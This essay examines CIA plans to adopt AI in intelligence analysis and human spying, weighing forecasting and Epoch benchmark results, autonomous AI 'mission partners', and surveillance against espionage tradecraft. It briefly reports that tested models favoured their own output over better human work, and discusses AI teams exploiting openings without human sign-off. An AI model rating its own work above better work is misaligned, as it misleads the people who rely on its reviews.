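Data also matter. The CIA is still standardizing its data, and a better model is of limited use to analysts if it can't search their files. Within China, the country's intelligence services also have the government's cameras and phone records. Matching a face to a phone doesn't require a model that can write code or solve mathematics problems, so China could trail on every index and still be very good at catching CIA officers.

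## Where later CIA leaders and other writers agree or disagree with Burns

The CIA's current leaders agree with Burns that humans should make the final judgments, but they plan to give AI much more of the work that leads up to them. They also want to adopt AI faster and accept more mistakes as they do. Writers outside the leadership disagree with Burns more sharply, especially about the future of human spying.

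### Will AI assist analysts or take over their work?

In 2024, when the agencies were deciding how far to trust chatbots, skeptics argued that AI should remain an assistant because of the kind of question analysts answer. A president wants to know what a handful of foreign leaders intend. The evidence is usually thin and contradictory, and the other side may have planted some of it. The skeptics argued that intelligence failures come from unusual events, while language models learn what usually happens. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, quotes one of them, the national security futurist Zachery Tyson Brown, who wrote that no amount of data "will permit the forecasting of novel events". The skeptics were happy to let software summarize reports and edit prose, but they wanted a person to decide which sources to believe.

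Brown's point supports the case for human analysts less than it seems to. If no amount of data can predict a novel event, people can't predict it either, and the CIA still has to rely on whichever produces better guesses, analysts or AI.

Intelligence agencies have long collected information, processed it, analyzed it and delivered it, one step after another. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) argue that data now arrive too fast for that and that AI should do more of the work. They want teams of people and AI to do all the steps at once. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and the other two worked on digital and AI strategy at the agency. Their paper appeared in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, but they were not speaking for the agency.

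Grunspan and colleagues expect the change to come in phases. AI would first take over repetitive tasks while officers check its output. It would then become a collaborator that combines sources while officers guide the hypotheses. Finally, it would act as a "strategic partner" that monitors world events and finds and exploits openings to influence an adversary, while people oversee it and make the final decisions. They acknowledge that this depends on substantial advances in AI.

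The last phase goes well beyond analysis. Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects that the plan could blur the line between analyzing events and advocating a policy or an operation. An analyst whose team is trying to make Beijing back down will want to see signs that the effort is working. It's also unclear which final decisions people would still make if the AI exploits openings "autonomously" and teams act without asking their superiors. US law requires the president to approve covert action, which includes most secret campaigns to influence foreign governments, so a team could not lawfully start one on its own.

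Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, took a position between these two in a speech on 9 April 2026 to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he promised to build AI "coworkers" into the platforms that analysts use. The software would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for analysts to review. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports a two-year timetable. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that people would continue to make the important decisions.

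Burns could have said the same about thinking and deciding. But Ellis would also let AI help write key judgments, the short conclusions at the front of an intelligence assessment, which may be all that a busy official reads. Burns wanted AI to get analysts through the material so that they could reach conclusions. Analysts could still reject a draft, but Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a Harvard researcher, found in an experiment with recruiters that people using a high-quality AI tool grew careless and let it take over. If analysts behave the same way, they may check drafts least carefully once the drafts are usually good.

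Ellis's longer-term forecast differed more from Burns's view. He said that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Burns had said AI wouldn't replace analysts. Ellis did not contradict him, but an agency where each officer manages a team of AI agents may need fewer officers.

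Ellis also revealed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much the AI did. Defense One reports only that AI generated it, while Semafor reports that no human was involved. Legaltech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an admiring blog post, credits the report to the Directorate of Operations, which Defense One does not mention. That directorate mostly writes up what its sources have provided and leaves the interpretation to analysts, so if the blog is right, the AI may have done something closer to the digesting that Burns had in mind than to analysis.

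Forecasting contests publicly test whether AI can predict events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from the prediction site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

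Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

AI does worse at open-ended research. Epoch AI has been giving models tasks from its staff's work. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described 11 of them, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models averaged 65 percent in that round. In February, AI had failed every task when a colleague tried to automate his job.

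Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the standard it expects of its employees. The models had difficulty picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. This preference complicates Ellis's plan to have AI compare drafts with the agency's standards, particularly if AI helped write the drafts.

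Burns thought only human analysts could work out the consequences of an event. The forecasting results are evidence against this view, since whether a border clash will spread is a question about consequences. But the Epoch results support it, because the models were poor at picking out what matters, which is necessary to answer a president's "So what?"

Neither result is conclusive for secret intelligence. Forecasting contests use questions worded so that a judge can score the answers. CIA analysts often have to identify the question themselves, and they work partly from secret reports that an adversary may have faked. Their warnings can also change the outcome. If the president deters an invasion that the CIA predicted, the forecast looks wrong even though it was useful.

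Epoch's tasks resemble an analyst's daily work more closely, but they are few and come from a single organization, whose staff set the standard. Models could also shrink the CIA's workforce without meeting such a standard, because an imperfect draft can still save an analyst hours. The agency could learn more by giving the same classified files to analysts and to a model, then having reviewers grade the results without knowing who or what produced them. The model might do better because it can read all the files, or the analysts might do better if they are more skilled at spotting deception.

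### Does AI make human spies more useful or less?

Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher who once recruited and ran agents for the CIA in Latin America, expects human spies to matter more. AI makes technical collection, such as satellite photography and intercepting calls, cheaper for everyone. Anyone can already buy a sharp satellite image, so having one gives a government less of an advantage than it used to. Information that rivals can't easily get becomes more valuable, and Mulligan thinks this includes foreign leaders' intentions and information on computers with no outside connection.

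He compares the change to betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers with statistical models began to beat the experienced bettors who could see when a horse was unwell. Now every serious gambler has the models and the odds already reflect them, so the remaining advantage increasingly comes from instinct.

AI also produces convincing fakes. Suppose a government hides each important phone call among ten fake ones. The CIA could intercept all eleven and not know which was real, but an agent in the right ministry might know.

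Finally, Mulligan argues that older ways of passing secrets become more valuable if people can no longer trust what reaches them electronically, or if AI helps break encryption. These include the dead drop, where one person leaves material in a hiding place for another to collect, and the brush pass, a quick handover between two people walking past each other. He expects both to remain usable even if humans lose control of an AI system that has compromised phones and email.

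Surveillance is the biggest problem for this argument, because dead drops and brush passes happen in streets full of cameras. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that spy services must either find more extreme workarounds or accept how hard it is to hide and "learn to fight in the light". SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) recommends that agencies rebuild human intelligence around AI, with an accountable person making the final decision to recruit someone. It warns that they otherwise risk becoming irrelevant to policymakers.

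Mulligan accepts much of this. He describes drones that could follow an officer around the clock, and software that could flag a possible brush pass, identify the passerby by face and start tracking that person too. But he replies that a system can record an act without being able to interpret it. Scores of people drop paper cups in every city each day, and it isn't clear how any system could identify which cup holds a memory card. A security service can, however, investigate every cup dropped by someone it already suspects. Mulligan concludes that cover will matter more, and that more officers will need to work without an official link to the US government.

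That reply works only while the officer's cover holds. If a service identifies the officer years later, it can search old recordings for everyone who stopped where the officer dropped a cup. The journalist David Ignatius, in a passage Mulligan quotes, points out that waiting a week to collect the package would not protect the agent.

Mulligan makes a good case that secrets from well-placed people will be worth more, but he doesn't show that the CIA will be able to get as many of them. He says his argument about value holds even if the total supply of human intelligence falls. A smaller supply seems the most likely outcome, with fewer agents who are each more valuable and more dangerous to meet.

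Agents may also become harder to believe. Someone who wants money from the CIA can give a chatbot the names of colleagues and some past reports, and get back plausible secrets to sell. This weakens the argument about fake phone calls, since the agent who vouches for a call may be inventing things too. Mulligan would use AI to check on agents, for example by using drones to confirm that they work where they say they do. He also cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to be less accurate in the field.

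Burns's claim that some secrets will always need a human collector is narrower than Mulligan's prediction that human intelligence will grow in importance. The surveillance objection weakens Burns's claim less, because a secret can require a human source even when no officer can safely reach one. Mulligan also states a condition that Burns left out, which is that people must still have access to information worth stealing. If foreign governments hand much of their planning to AI systems, fewer officials will know anything useful.

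Burns and Mulligan have similar views on technique. Burns and Moore wanted to use AI to test the secrecy of their operations, and Mulligan would also use it to choose meeting sites and plan routes. He adds that a rival can use the same tools to predict those choices, so officers should include some idiosyncratic decisions of their own.

Mulligan also wants every officer to learn enough about AI to recognize when a source says something valuable about it. The CIA seems to be collecting more on the subject, since Ellis said in April that it had doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology, according to Defense One. That is some evidence that this work continued after the technology center closed, although the number of reports doesn't show how useful they were.

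### How much risk should the CIA accept to adopt AI quickly?

In his June 2026 speech, Ratcliffe said the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He said it could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. The best reason to agree with him is that waiting also does harm, though the harm is harder to see. An analyst who never reaches the crucial message in a pile of untranslated ones has failed as badly as one who trusted a bad summary. The agency also discovers many of a tool's errors by using it. Slow approval would waste the short American lead over China.

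In 2024, skeptics warned that chatbots produce likely sequences of words and so can state falsehoods as fluently as truths. In 2023, a lawyer had become notorious for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Skeptics also worried that officers would absorb a model's biases and keep them after they stopped using it. Above all, they feared that depending on AI would make an agency vulnerable. They wanted to introduce it slowly, mainly to aid human analysis.

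Models have improved a lot since then, though Mulligan wrote in 2026 that they still sometimes invent things. Dependence is still a worry with better models, and may become a bigger one, because people rely most on tools that rarely fail.

Ratcliffe's approach works well where mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. If a translation tool garbles Chinese place names, a fluent officer will soon notice, and the agency can fix or replace the tool. But if software introduces a wrong idea about Putin's intentions into an assessment, the agency may not find out for years. In operations, some mistakes are permanent. If an officer follows a route that software recommended and leads a security service to an agent, the agent will be in prison by the time the agency corrects the software.

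A risk that is smart in translation could therefore be reckless in the field. Ratcliffe did not say how he would tell the two apart, beyond insisting that "only people can decide which path to follow". Burns did not offer a rule either, but in most of the uses he described, an officer could check the output against the original material.

Ellis was more cautious about suppliers. He warned against letting "the whims of a single company" limit the CIA's use of AI and said the agency wanted to buy from several, according to Defense One. He named no company, but earlier in 2026 Anthropic had declined to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company's products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic went to court over the move.

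Supporters of Ellis's position can argue that elected officials, not a company's managers, should decide how a spy agency uses its tools within the law. The company can respond that a supplier is entitled to set terms for what it sells, and may know better than the buyer where its product is unsafe. Having several suppliers protects the CIA if one refuses a task, but not if all of them set similar limits. It also protects the agency from decisions made in Washington, such as the president's order, which covered all uses of Anthropic's products, while the company's own terms ruled out only particular ones.

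If the CIA uses several suppliers, it must vet and secure each product, and some officers will end up with a weaker model than others. Burns's technology chief had nevertheless favored the same kind of flexibility two years earlier, when he told his teams not to commit early.
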